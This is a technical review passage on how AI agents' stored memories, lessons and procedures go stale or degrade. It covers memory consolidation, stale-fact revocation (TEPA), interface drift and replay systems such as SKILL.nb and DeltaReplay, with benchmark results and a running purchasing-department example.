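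In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the lessons were most useful after about 20 steps, then became steadily less useful up to step 100. A similar decline occurred in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that turns past runs into reusable workflows. An agent scored 0.64 with workflows from 8 examples but only 0.20 with workflows from 128, the same as with no memory. Raw records of the same shopping sessions remained useful as their number grew.

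Their most telling experiment used 19 ARC-AGI-style puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and asked it to write lessons from them. When it processed all the solutions in one update, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. The puzzles and solutions were identical, so the update schedule must account for the difference.

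Testing a model on puzzles it has already solved can exaggerate a decline, because some of the original successes may have been lucky. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the decline on the 19 puzzles, because the model solved all of them under the single update. The researchers also ran a larger test of 33 puzzles ten times. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The drop after one pass is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, but the drop after ten is far larger.

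Stronger models also had this problem. In another test, a coding agent could inspect, revise or delete anything in its memory. The table shows its accuracy with four models.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved before they declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished ahead of where it started, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up doing worse than they would have with no memory. A company that judged such a memory by its first few weeks could easily miss the later decline.

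Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three ways the lessons go wrong. The model may group experiences that don't belong together, such as by drawing one lesson from placing orders and returning goods. It may remove the condition under which a lesson applies. If E3 became "Orders need finance approval", the agent would send a 40-euro order for pens to finance. The model may also generalise from too narrow a range of cases, as the agent did in E4 when it inferred a preferred supplier from one order.

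Repeated revision compounds these errors because each new version starts from the last one, as happens when an agent with a full context window summarizes its earlier summaries. A single pass over the original records avoids this. Batches that mixed kinds of task also did more damage than batches of one kind, which gave better lessons.

The obvious precaution is to keep the original records. When agents could choose whether to keep raw records, delete them or turn them into lessons, they mostly kept them, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons every round. Agents that wrote no lessons did just as well. The same paper also compares ACE with putting all past logs in the context window, using AppWorld. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was 66% accurate without memory and 73% accurate with the logs. With ACE, it reached 76% when ACE had correct answers to learn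 from, but only 65% when it didn't. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, the logs raised accuracy from 14% to 23%, while ACE lowered it to 10% even with the correct answers. The advantage reported in ACE's own paper therefore doesn't carry over to every model.

However, an agent can't keep loading all its logs forever. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that a long-lived agent will eventually need to condense its experience, but recommend keeping the records and deciding deliberately when to condense them.

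### Keeping the records underneath

In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) describe a system that condenses experience without discarding the records. It has three layers, much like Karpathy's wiki. The bottom layer holds complete, immutable records of the agent's attempts. The middle layer is a wiki of recurring failures and successful strategies. The top layer holds skills, the written procedures the agent reads when it does a task.

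In each round, the agent attempts a set of training tasks, and a second model, the Wiki Maintainer, studies a sample of the records of these attempts and patches the relevant wiki pages. A third model, the Skill Proposer, reads the wiki and suggests a change to one skill. A program then tests the changed skills on a separate set of tasks with known answers and keeps the change only if the score beats the previous best. If the change fails, the program restores the old skills but leaves all the Maintainer's edits in the wiki and adds a record of the failed proposal.

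Tang and colleagues describe a case in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where the agent kept picking objects up and putting them back. The Skill Proposer first proposed a skill on goal-directed action, which failed the test. With that failure on record, it then proposed a much more specific rule against returning an object to the place it came from, which passed.

To measure how much the wiki contributes, the researchers removed it and its Maintainer. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 40.4% with no skills, 48.7% with skills developed without the wiki, and 63.7% with skills developed from it. Several differences between the studies could explain why the wiki helped here when continual consolidation did harm in the other study. WikiSkill ran for at most eight rounds, while some of the declines in the other study took hundreds of steps to appear. Its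 Maintainer also patches pages rather than rewriting the whole wiki and can return to the original records, and a lesson affects the agent only through a skill that has passed a test. The experiments don't separate these differences, so they can't show which matters most.

The test protects the skills but not the wiki, which Tang and colleagues never roll back. A false page stays until the Maintainer happens to correct it, and can influence every new proposal until then. The test also needs tasks with known answers, which a purchasing department would have to assemble from past orders and keep up to date.

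### Consolidation between sessions

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a process that consolidates an agent's or assistant's memory in the background. Both companies call it "dreaming".

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the version in ChatGPT. When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. These notes often went stale. A first version of dreaming followed in April 2025 to supplement the notes, and in 2026 OpenAI built a new memory system on top of it. A background process draws on many past conversations to produce an up-to-date picture of the user, including facts mentioned only in passing. It also revises entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, the system later rewrites a plan to visit Singapore in July as a trip the user took in July 2026.

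An update process can tell from the date that July has ended, but not that a company has raised its approval threshold. To catch that kind of change, it needs a conversation that mentions the change, and it must then recognise that the new figure replaces the old one.

Users can review the result on a memory summary page, where they can correct or add information and specify which topics ChatGPT should bring up. According to OpenAI's help pages, the summary may leave out some details or sources that the memory can draw on. A user who finds no mention of a former employer therefore can't be certain that ChatGPT has stopped using that information. The option "Don't mention this again" makes future references less likely but leaves the original source in place. Another option deletes the remembered information in the summary and turns memory off, but doesn't delete past chats. ChatGPT may also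 list sources beneath an answer, such as an earlier chat or a file, which can help a user trace a mistake.

Anthropic's version is for developers who build on its Claude Managed Agents service. Anthropic announced it on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a research preview of a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and existing memory stores, looks for patterns and curates the memories. One aim is to find mistakes that recur across sessions, which an agent working on a single job is unlikely to notice.

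The ARC-AGI experiment suggests asking whether each pass of any such process returns to the original conversations or mostly revises its own previous summary. The first resembles the single update that did no damage, and the second resembles the schedule under which GPT-5.4 lost the ability to solve nearly half the puzzles. OpenAI reports that the new system recalls relevant facts better, but its evaluation rewards answers that use the right context and does not directly measure how much true detail the background process has discarded.

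### Counting the evidence against an old fact

Keeping the original records prevents the loss of detail, but an agent can still use stale entries. For example, if it retrieves the record of a 6,000-euro order that needed approval, it may apply the old approval threshold instead of the current one.

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to take such evidence out of use. TEPA gives each entry a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the current claim. For E1, the key might be "approval threshold" and the value "5,000 euros". Two pieces of evidence conflict if they have the same key but incompatible values. Each entry also has a support count *s*, a conflict count *f*, a creation time and a state. An entry starts as a hypothesis, becomes active once enough evidence supports it, and is revoked if later evidence contradicts it. The agent can retrieve only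 active entries, but revoked ones stay in an archive.

From the two counts, TEPA estimates how likely the entry is to be valid still:

*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

This is the posterior mean, the average estimate after combining the evidence with a neutral starting assumption. The added 1 and 2 represent that assumption. With no evidence, *q* is 1/2, and one observation can't move it to 0 or 1.

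TEPA revokes an active entry if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the key has at least three outcomes and the recent success rate is below 0.34.

Suppose three orders have confirmed the 5,000-euro threshold. Then *s* = 3, *f* = 0 and *q* = 4/5 = 0.80. The company raises the threshold to 10,000 euros without telling the agent. The agent sends a 6,000-euro order to finance, which returns it with a note that approval now starts at 10,000. This conflict lowers *q* to 4/6, or about 0.67. A second returned order lowers it to 4/7, or about 0.57. The first condition would revoke E1 only after nine conflicts, when *q* reaches 4/14, or about 0.29. If twenty orders had confirmed the old threshold, it would take 49 conflicts.

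The second condition prevents a long history from protecting a stale entry. If "recent" means the last three outcomes, only one of them supports E1 after the second returned order, so the success rate is 0.33 and TEPA revokes the entry. The new threshold becomes a candidate after three supporting observations. If it starts with those three, its *q* is 0.80, above the 0.6 required to make it active. Between the second and third returned orders, the store has no active threshold, so the agent has to ask or look the rule up, which is safer than relying on 5,000.

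Revoking E1 does not change E3, which has a different key but depends on the same figure. Counting is also slow compared with a person, who can correct E1 as soon as finance sends out a memo announcing a change. TEPA's counts are more useful when nobody announces the change and the agent has to infer it from what happens.

### When stale memory is worse than none

Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on streams of 160 tasks, divided into four phases of 40, in which the correct tool changed partway through. During the "full reversal" phase, the tool that had worked before became wrong. The researchers compared TEPA with an agent that had no memory and with two simpler rules: append-only memory, which keeps every entry active, and last-write-wins memory, which keeps only the latest value for each key.

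Over 50 randomly generated streams, the success rates during full reversal were 0.210 for append-only memory, 0.210 for last-write-wins, 0.309 for no memory and 0.950 for TEPA. The researchers express the harm from stale entries as a pollution index, the share of the no-memory success rate that a memory destroys:

(0.309 − 0.210) / 0.309 ≈ 0.32

The agent with append-only memory succeeded about a third less often than it would have with no memory. TEPA failed about two tasks in 40, mostly just after the change, before enough contrary evidence had built up. When the researchers removed only revocation from TEPA, its success rate dropped to 0.211.

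Last-write-wins is supposed to replace old values, but it did no better than append-only in this test because it stored only successful experiences. After the reversal, the agent kept trying the old tool and failing, so it had no new success to overwrite the stale entry. A version that also recorded failures might have stopped relying on the old tool, so this one is a weak baseline for TEPA.

Whether a stale entry does more harm than the rest of the memory does good depends on three quantities. Let ξ be the probability that the agent retrieves the stale value, η the probability that it then follows it, and *b* the improvement that the still-correct entries bring compared with no memory. Stale memory is worse than none when

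ξη > *b*

Suppose the guide supplies the old threshold on 60% of orders and the agent follows it half the time, causing mistakes on 30% of orders. If the correct entries prevent mistakes on only 20%, the company would do better to switch the guide off. A stale entry is especially likely to reach the agent because it is still on the right topic.

The balance also depends on how well the agent does without memory. In a second test, a user's preferences changed and fresh feedback in the session revealed the new ones. The agent with no memory succeeded 83.7% of the time during full reversal because it used the feedback. Append-only memory reduced this to 13.8%. A fuller version of TEPA, which tries out a candidate entry on three test tasks before activating it, reached 87.2%. It avoided the damage done by append-only memory, but over the whole stream it was statistically indistinguishable from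 having no memory, since there was little for a memory to add in that setting.

Append-only memory works well while nothing changes. TEPA's lead over it shrinks from 0.740 to 0.167 when averaged over all four phases of the tool test. A company whose rules rarely change would therefore gain less from TEPA than the reversal figures suggest.

### Results outside the scripted tests

In these tests of changed tools and preferences, a fixed program rather than a language model acted on whatever the memory supplied, so that random variation in a model's answers couldn't affect the comparison. This isolates the effect of revocation, but a real model might notice that two entries disagree, or try another tool after a failure. A version of the tool test that processed real files gave almost the same results, but it also used a fixed program.

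The researchers also supplied the keys through a schema, a fixed set of categories, so all the evidence about a given tool was filed under the right key. In an office, one employee might write "approval limit" and another "large-order threshold", and software that treated these as two keys would never detect a conflict between them. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 10% of the keys, TEPA's success during full reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.886. With 20% corrupted, it fell to 0.777.

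The conflict-resolution tasks in MemoryAgentBench give a real language model a long list of facts, some of which replace earlier ones, and the model must answer from the current version. A single-hop question needs one fact, such as the current threshold. A multi-hop question needs a chain of facts, such as which department approves orders from the supplier that replaced Norda. The table shows the share of answers that contained the correct text when Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Lengths are in tokens, and a dash means the paper reports no score.

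| Questions | Length of the material | Append-only | Last-write-wins | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 6,000 | 0.583 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Single-hop | 32,000 | – | – | 0.680 |
| Single-hop | 262,000 | 0.350 | – | 0.000 |
| Multi-hop | 6,000 | 0.080 | – | 0.040 |

On short lists of plainly stated facts, replacing the old value was enough, and TEPA's counts and archive added nothing. On multi-hop questions, every method did badly. Revoking a wrong fact doesn't help a method find the next fact it needs to reach the answer. At the greatest length, TEPA answered no questions correctly, while the simpler append-only memory answered 35% correctly. These harder tests used only 20 to 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but TEPA's fall to zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

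These results come from one team testing its own method, TEPA. The team cites LongMemEval-V2, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether long-term memory can make an agent as useful as an experienced colleague, but did not run TEPA on it.

### Lessons that have no key

Keys suit facts with a single current value. They suit general advice less well, because "check the supplier's stock before ordering" may help with one order and waste time on another without any other entry contradicting it. Qian and Ren (2026), in *EvoGraph-Mem*, keep a record of where each such lesson has helped and where it has failed. When a new task arrives, their system finds similar past tasks and scores each active lesson that has helped with at least one of them:

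*r* = *p* − λ*n*

Here *p* is the number of similar tasks in which the lesson helped, *n* is the number in which it failed, and λ sets how heavily failures count. With λ = 1, a lesson scores 1 if it helped with four similar orders and failed with three. It ranks below a lesson that helped with two and never failed.

After each task, a language model keeps, archives, or revises each lesson the agent used. Keeping a lesson records another success for it. Revising one archives the old wording and creates a new entry. Separately, the model may add a new lesson. Archived lessons stay on record, but the agent no longer retrieves them.

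With GPT-4o-mini, the system averaged 47.5% across a set of planning games and two tests of answering questions and checking claims, compared with 43.2% for G-Memory, the graph memory it builds on, and 36.4% for an agent with no memory. It used 73% more tokens than the agent with no memory. The tests show that the method can restrain over-general advice, but they provide little evidence about stale entries because they did not involve facts that changed over time.

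Two of the update rules look risky. The first lets the model archive a lesson after a single bad outcome, whereas TEPA waits for several. If an order fails because the supplier's site is down, the model might blame sound advice and archive it, and none of the listed operations would restore it. The second gives a revised lesson all the successes of the wording it replaces and none of the failures. If the system changed "approval starts at 5,000 euros" to "approval starts at 10,000 euros", every order that had confirmed the old figure would count as evidence for the new one, and a person reading the entry would wrongly think the new rule was well tested.

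### A correct store can still produce a wrong answer

Suppose the guide now gives the threshold as 10,000 euros and keeps the old figure in its archive. It also correctly records the Lisbon office's own threshold of 3,000 euros. An agent placing an order for the head office might retrieve and use the Lisbon figure. Correcting the guide wouldn't prevent this, because both thresholds are already recorded correctly.

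*Memory, Know Your Place* (Hu, Shuai and Chien, 2026) separates two requirements. The store must hold what is currently true, and only entries that apply to the present question may affect the answer. The paper's system, PLACE, adds a control for each requirement to Mem0, an existing memory system. When a fact changes, the write control works out what the store should now contain, makes the change and reads the store back to check that it took effect. When a question arrives, the read control filters entries by subject, scope, date and status before the software trims the results to fit the context window, so an entry that doesn't apply can't reach the model just because its wording closely matches the question.

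The researchers tested each control separately and both together, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. These are the results for the larger model. "Full success" required a correct store, the right entries given to the model, and a correct answer.

| Controls | Correctness of the store | Correctness of answers | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.488 | 0.682 | 0.000 |
| Write control only | 1.000 | 0.793 | 0.417 |
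| Read control only | 0.488 | 0.653 | 0.000 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.713 | 0.667 |

With neither control, the agent's answers scored well above its memory store. A model can answer correctly from the recent conversation while the store still holds the old fact, which then causes a mistake in a later session when that conversation is no longer available. Someone who checks only the agent's answers will miss the outdated fact in the store. The read control alone produced no full successes, since a filter can't supply a fact that the store lacks.

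To test whether irrelevant entries affected the answers, the researchers asked the same question twice, with the same applicable facts but a different irrelevant history. With a correct store and no read control, the answer changed in 6 of 48 pairs. With the read control, it never changed. Adding the read control to the write control lowered the correctness of answers on the larger model but raised it slightly on the smaller one, from 0.618 to 0.654.

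The store's perfect scores depended a good deal on the set-up. The researchers tested one history of 302 turns and gave the write control each change in a trusted, structured form that specified the fact, its new value and its scope. In the purchasing case, software would first have to recognise that an email from finance announces a new threshold and work out whether that threshold applies to Lisbon.

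## When the website, app or tool that a procedure describes changes

When finance changes the threshold in E1, someone in the company knows about it. E2 can go out of date without anyone in the company knowing, because the firm that runs the purchasing site can release a new version overnight that moves a button. Researchers call such changes interface drift. The agent rarely gets notice of them and may discover a change in the middle of an order or not at all.

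### Four ways E2 can fail

In E2, the agent clicks "New request" at the top right and then picks a supplier. The table shows four changes that could break it. In the third, the company has stored E2 as a call to the site's ordering tool instead of a series of clicks.

| Change | What happens on the site | When it raises an error | When it fails silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved or renamed control | "New request" moves to a side menu and becomes "Create order" | A script looks for the old label and finds nothing | A script clicks the old position and hits another button |
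| Reordered flow | The site asks for a delivery address before the supplier | The script looks for the supplier list and finds nothing | The script picks the first item of whatever list appears |
| Changed tool signature | The field `supplier` becomes `vendor_id` | The tool rejects a call with an unknown field | The tool ignores the unknown field and uses a default supplier |
| Same screen, new meaning | "New request" used to save a draft and now sends a binding order | Never at this step, because the click works | Always |

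In the first three rows, whether anyone notices the change depends largely on the form of the stored step. Code that searches for an exact label stops when the label disappears, whereas code that clicks a fixed point on the screen keeps running. An agent that follows a written instruction can often work out from the page that "New request" is now called "Create order", but it may also choose a button that only resembles the right one.

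The fourth change isn't visible on the screen. To detect it, someone has to check the result, such as whether the order's status is "draft" or "sent", or read the software company's release notes.

### Changes in tools and APIs

An API (application programming interface) is the set of calls through which one program uses another. Each call has a schema, which lists the fields it must contain. API makers usually publish the schema and announce breaking changes, which should make stored API calls safer to rely on than stored steps for a web page, but only if a program checks the stored calls against the current schema. Du reports that such checks on stored tool-use records are essential but rarely implemented. Without them, a growing share of the records becomes invalid. Du compares the remedy to how software projects track the version of every library they use. For E2, that would mean recording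 the version of the ordering tool on which the stored call last worked.

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies changes that don't affect what a tool does. It adds outdated examples to the tool's description, renames the fields in its schema, or surrounds it with other tools whose descriptions overlap. An agent might follow the outdated examples even if its memory were perfect, because they are in the tool's own documentation. When a call is invalid, the paper's system checks it against the schema and makes a limited repair. If the named tool no longer exists, the system looks for a match among the available tools.

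Validation of this kind would catch a call that uses `supplier` where the tool now expects `vendor_id`. It wouldn't catch a change in the unit of `amount` from euros to cents, because the old call would still be valid. The agent would have to notice that an order for 60 euros' worth of paper had gone through at 60 cents. Agents appear to be poor at this. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a paper on code repairs that models make after an API changes, cites an experiment in which Kraishan injected faults into agents' tools. The agents flagged plausible but wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

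Bench2Robust, a set of tests mentioned in the same paper, includes episodes in which no working route remains. The agent should then stop and tell someone. Its stored procedure may instead lead it to keep trying, since a procedure that has always worked implies that a working route exists.

### Older repairs to scrapers and test scripts

Programmers had this problem long before language models. A wrapper is a program that extracts data, such as prices, from fixed places in a web page. After a redesign, the wrapper may return nothing, which is easy to notice, or return the wrong text. People who maintain wrappers therefore check both that the program ran and that its output still looks right, for example that a price still looks like a price.

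Software testers have similar trouble with scripts that click through a website to check whether it works. A script finds each button with a locator, an expression that describes the button's place or properties in the page's code. Some tools try to write locators that survive small changes, as the 2016 algorithm ROBULA+ did. Others repair the script after it breaks, as WATER did in 2011. *DeltaReplay* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work on phone apps, where researchers have repaired recorded test scripts for new versions or adapted them to other apps by matching the meaning of each step. The matching is still imperfect, and the repairs take extra time on the device.

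A broken test script can stop, because the tester wants to know that it failed. An agent still has a task to finish, such as placing an order. Unlike a test script, it can read the new page and improvise, but it may then overlook the only sign that something important has changed.

### A notebook with several versions of each step

El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026), in *SKILL.nb*, describe a system that lets an agent improvise within limits. It stores each workflow as a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code and keeps the output beneath each piece of code. Every accepted change creates a new version, and the old ones remain available. A step has five parts:

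*s*ᵢ = ⟨*I*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ, Γᵢ, *M*ᵢ⟩

If the company stored the first half of E2 this way, the parts might be:

- *I*, the **intent**: open the form for a new order.
- *P*, the **procedure**: click "New request" at the top right and wait for the list of suppliers.
- *C*, the **code**: a browser command that finds the button by its label and clicks it.
- Γ, the **gates**: before the step, check that the user is logged in; after it, check that a list of suppliers is on the page.
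- *M*, the **metadata**: labels that help the agent find the step for similar tasks.

The code is optional, and many steps have none. The gates are small programs that check what the browser shows, such as the page's address, its text or the values in a form. They always return the same result for the same page, whereas a language model judging a screenshot might not.

When the agent reaches a step, it runs the first gate. If that fails, it works out what has changed and tries to put it right. It then tries the code. If the code doesn't get the page through the second gate, the agent follows the written procedure, and if that fails too, it works from the intent alone:

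*C*ᵢ → *P*ᵢ → *I*ᵢ

Suppose "New request" has become "Create order" in a side menu. The code finds no button with the old label, which would make a plain script fail entirely. Here, the agent reads the procedure, looks for an equivalent and clicks "Create order". The list of suppliers appears, so the second gate passes and the agent moves to the next step, which may still run as code.

The gates can also become outdated. If the second gate had checked for the heading "New request", it would have rejected the correct form after the renaming, and the agent would have tried one method after another without success. A false alarm on the step that submits the order could lead the agent to submit the same order again by the next method. A gate should therefore check for something that a redesign is unlikely to change, and the gate after a submission should check for the order itself.

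If at least a quarter of a workflow's steps fail or need repair in one run, the agent replans the remaining steps. None of this changes the stored notebook directly. The agent submits its repairs as proposals, and separate maintenance agents later check them against recorded runs before releasing a new version. The maintenance agents can't always test a repair by running it. El Hattami and colleagues give the example of a request to merge two branches of code, where repeating the step would create a second request. Repeating an order for supplies would likewise create a second order.

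A notebook can hold the same instructions and code as an ordinary Markdown file, and can also record beside each step whether the agent ran the code or only read it, which gate failed, and what the page looked like at the time. This record helps a person find out why an order went wrong. However, a notebook is bulkier than a Markdown file, and its versions are harder to compare line by line.

### When a step loses its code

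A step gets code once enough recorded runs support it. When the number of accepted repairs to the step reaches a threshold, it loses the code, which the paper calls demotion, but the written procedure stays. If a button moves with every release, repairing the code would soon take more work than the code saves, so the agent might as well look for the button each time.

Retirement, which here means revoking a whole workflow, depends on the repair burden:

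ρ = (1/*n*) · Σ min(1, *r*ᵢ / *c*)

Here *n* is the number of steps, *r*ᵢ is the number of tokens used by accepted repairs to step *i*, and *c* is the number used by the largest single repair in the calibration records. Suppose an ordering workflow has four steps and *c* is 20,000 tokens. If repairs to one step have used 30,000 tokens and the others have needed none, that step counts as 1, the maximum, and ρ is 0.25. Further repairs to that step would not raise ρ. The measure also gives little weight to a vital repair that used few tokens, as El Hattami and colleagues acknowledge.

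To set these thresholds, the system tries out candidate values on past decisions. It keeps a value only if it can be fairly confident that no more than 5% of the decisions would have done damage. With no damage at all in *n* past cases, the upper confidence limit is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* ≈ 1.645

The limit falls to 5% only when *n* reaches 52. A type of workflow with only a handful of recorded cases therefore can't have its own threshold, and the system sends decisions for that type to maintenance review. A purchasing team that places a few unusual orders a month will probably do much of this upkeep by review.

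### Moving from GitLab 15 to GitLab 18

GitLab is a web application for managing software projects. El Hattami and colleagues took 180 GitLab tasks from WebArena-Verified, a checked version of the WebArena benchmark, and had three systems build their memories on GitLab 15.7. They then upgraded the site to versions 16.11 and 18.9 with GitLab's own procedure, which left the projects and data in place, and ran the same tasks again.

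The researchers tested SKILL.nb, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which draws strategies from successes and failures. All three used the same language model, GPT-5.3 Codex. Each system attempted the tasks on the new versions under two conditions. In the fresh condition, it began with an empty memory. In the frozen condition, it began every task with its memory from version 15.7, and the researchers discarded anything it tried to save. The table shows the number of successes out of 180.

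| System | Version 16, fresh | Version 16, frozen | Version 18, fresh | Version 18, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 87 | 61 | 88 | 62 |
| ReasoningBank | 93 | 74 | 90 | 70 |
| SKILL.nb | 111 | 108 | 110 | 111 |

On version 18, Agent Workflow Memory had 26 fewer successes with the old memory than without it, and ReasoningBank had 20 fewer, while SKILL.nb did equally well either way. The first two methods often stored details such as the identifiers of buttons or the layout of a page. In GitLab 15.7, for example, a user opened a project's history by clicking a link labelled "48 Commits". Version 16.11 replaced the link with a "History" button, and version 18.9 moved the button. The new button also had an identifier meant for automated tools, which may be one reason why the newer versions were easier for agents with an empty memory.

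The table doesn't show that the rivals' old memories were worse than no memory. Systems could save what they learned on one task and use it on the next in the fresh condition but not in the frozen one, which may explain part of the gap. Running an agent without memory would have separated this effect from any harm done by old memories, but the researchers left theirs, CodeAct, out of this test. SKILL.nb's old notebooks were about as useful as new ones made on the current version, so starting with them neither helped nor hurt overall.

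The result fits the idea that gates and fallback protect an agent from drift, but the researchers did not test the gates separately on the upgraded site. They removed the gates only in an experiment on 258 hard tasks from the benchmark, where the software did not change.

| Version of SKILL.nb | Success | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 38.4% | 3.3% |
| Without gates | 32.6% | 18.6% |
| Written steps only | 33.3% | 8.8% |
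| Code only, no fallback | 31.0% | 14.7% |
| Without demotion or retirement | 34.1% | 12.4% |

Removing the gates increased regression, the share of previously successful tasks that failed after an update, more than any other change did. The differences in success are less certain because the confidence intervals for the complete system and the version without gates overlap, and the researchers tested only one ordering of the tasks.

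SKILL.nb was also more reliable than two other systems when the software stayed the same but requests varied. The researchers reworded the tasks, began some of them on different pages and repeated each one three times. SKILL.nb completed 91.7% of its previously solved tasks on all three repeats, compared with 76.2% for ReasoningBank and 71.6% for Agent Workflow Memory. Over five rounds of the full benchmark, SKILL.nb's success rate rose from 53.7% to 55.7%, while the other two systems' rates fell. Its rate dipped in the second round because the system demoted workflows it had created from little evidence late in the first.

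All the evidence about real drift comes from one application, whose makers kept its purpose and data intact. The upgrades moved many controls and reordered some flows, but the test did not isolate cases where a screen looked the same and did something new. Because the memory was frozen, the system also could not repair its notebooks on the new version, so the GitLab figures reflect only its fallback. El Hattami and colleagues say their experiments cover the creation of workflows better than their later correction. A company would also have to write good gates, because one that is too lax lets a wrong step through and one that is too strict causes needless fallbacks and repairs.

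### Checking a click before repeating it

Phone agents have more reason to replay stored actions, because calling a model for every tap makes them slow. *MobiAgent* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores past runs as a tree of screens and actions. Similar tasks often begin the same way, so a small model compares the new task with earlier ones and estimates how many of the opening steps the agent can repeat.

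A stored tap can be wrong even if the app hasn't been updated, since search results may change from day to day. When MobiAgent first taps an item, it records the item's position and content. Before repeating the tap, it reads the same area of the screen again. If the content has changed, it discards the stored action and uses the main model to choose a new one. When memory is full, it removes the least recently used entries.

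This check would stop the agent from clicking an empty corner after "New request" moved. It wouldn't detect that a button with the same label in the same place now sends a binding order. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that mistaken replays don't cause errors in the end, because the next screen will look unfamiliar and the model will usually go back. That is reasonable when the agent has opened the wrong page, but going back doesn't cancel an order it has already sent.

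The system replayed 30% to 60% of actions when simulated users spread their requests evenly, and 60% to 85% when most requests fell on a few common tasks. More than 99% of the replays were correct. Zhang, Feng and colleagues report no test in which an app was updated between recording and replay, so the 99% figure applies to apps that stayed much the same.

### Ranking old and new versions

MobiAgent discards a tap that no longer matches, whereas Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGNET*, keep both old and new forms and rank them. They observe that a button usually keeps its purpose when its appearance changes, as when Twitter's bird became an X, so MAGNET stores a description of what each button does with pictures of the forms it has taken. A second memory holds workflows with blanks for details such as an app's name, and it can keep several workflows for one goal.

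When the agent needs a memory, the system first selects the entries closest in meaning to the task. It then ranks them by their date of creation and by a retention score:

*R* = exp(−*g* / *n*)

Here *g* is the number of retrievals since the entry was last used, and *n* is the number of times the agent has retrieved it. Suppose the old version of E2 has been retrieved 20 times, most recently 10 retrievals ago. Its score is exp(−10/20), or about 0.61. A new version retrieved twice, most recently two retrievals ago, scores exp(−2/2), or about 0.37. The old version scores higher even though the new one is correct and more recent, and each further retrieval of the old version strengthens it, as happened with Norda in E4. Creation date would favor the new version, but neither measure records whether the instruction worked.

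MAGNET completed 42.62% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone use, against 40.98% for the next-best system, Agent-S. Those percentages correspond to 26 and 25 successes in a set of 61 tasks, so the lead may be a single task. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues started the agent with memories from another dataset and let it add new ones as it worked through AndroidWorld three times. Its success rate rose from 31.14% to 40.98%, and the share of retrieved workflows that came from the old dataset fell from 100% to 26%. The ranking can evidently let useful new memories displace old ones. But the old memories came from a different set of tasks, and the researchers did not test successive versions of the same app.

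### Deciding which parts of a record fit the new task

A procedure can also fail because the task has changed. A recording of an order for paper from Norda is no use as it stands to someone who wants toner from another supplier, even if every button is where it was. Bai and colleagues designed DeltaReplay to decide at each step how much of such a recording still applies. It makes no changes to the recording and has three options:

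- **Replay** the step, if the current screen matches and the step contains nothing specific to the old task.
- **Re-ground** the step, if it contains an old value such as "Norda", by replacing that value with the one in the new request.
- **Discard** the step and let the model choose an action as if it had no memory.

The program finds old values by comparing the wording of the two requests. It identifies a button by its surroundings in the page's structure, so it can still find one that has moved a short way down a list. MobiAgent would drop the stored tap in that case. If the button is gone, the model takes over.

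On 22 AndroidWorld tasks for which the memory held a recording with different details, an agent that replayed the recording exactly succeeded 9.1% of the time. The same model succeeded 63.6% of the time without memory and 86.4% with DeltaReplay. When Bai and colleagues removed DeltaReplay's check on the screen and its option to discard a step, success fell to 45.5%, which is worse than having no memory.

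Showing the model poorly matched recordings as advice also lowered its success rate. When the memory held only other tasks from the same app, an agent that received the most similar recordings in its prompt succeeded on 25.0% of tasks, compared with 39.6% without them. DeltaReplay reached 41.7% by discarding most of the recordings it found.

Bai and colleagues did not vary the version of any app, so these figures apply to changed tasks, not changed software. The system found its recordings using the benchmark's task labels, which a company's orders would not have. A language model judged whether each task succeeded.

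### Can an out-of-date procedure be harmless?

The designers of these systems treat a procedure that no longer fits as a danger. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, points out that using a procedure that doesn't fit the task may not cause a wrong answer, and that wrong answers may have other causes. To identify the errors that a procedure did cause, Cao gave a language model a shopping procedure, changed the task so that the procedure no longer fit, and looked for the specific mistake that following it would produce.

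The procedure was for buying several kinds of product as cheaply as possible. The model's steps were to search for each kind, reject items that only seemed to match, note the lowest price and add up those prices. The procedure didn't mention quantities or discounts. Cao wrote four pairs of tasks about almonds and rice crackers.

| What the procedure did not allow for | Correct total | Sign that the model followed the old procedure |
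|---|---|---|
| Four units of one product and three of the other | $17 | $5, the two lowest prices added once each |
| A complete table of products instead of search results | $5.10 | A request to search, or a complaint that information is missing |
| A $5 discount on one particular pair of items | $7 | $8, the two cheapest items without the discount |
| A $5 discount that may depend on matching promotion groups | $7 | $8, or a failure to match the groups |

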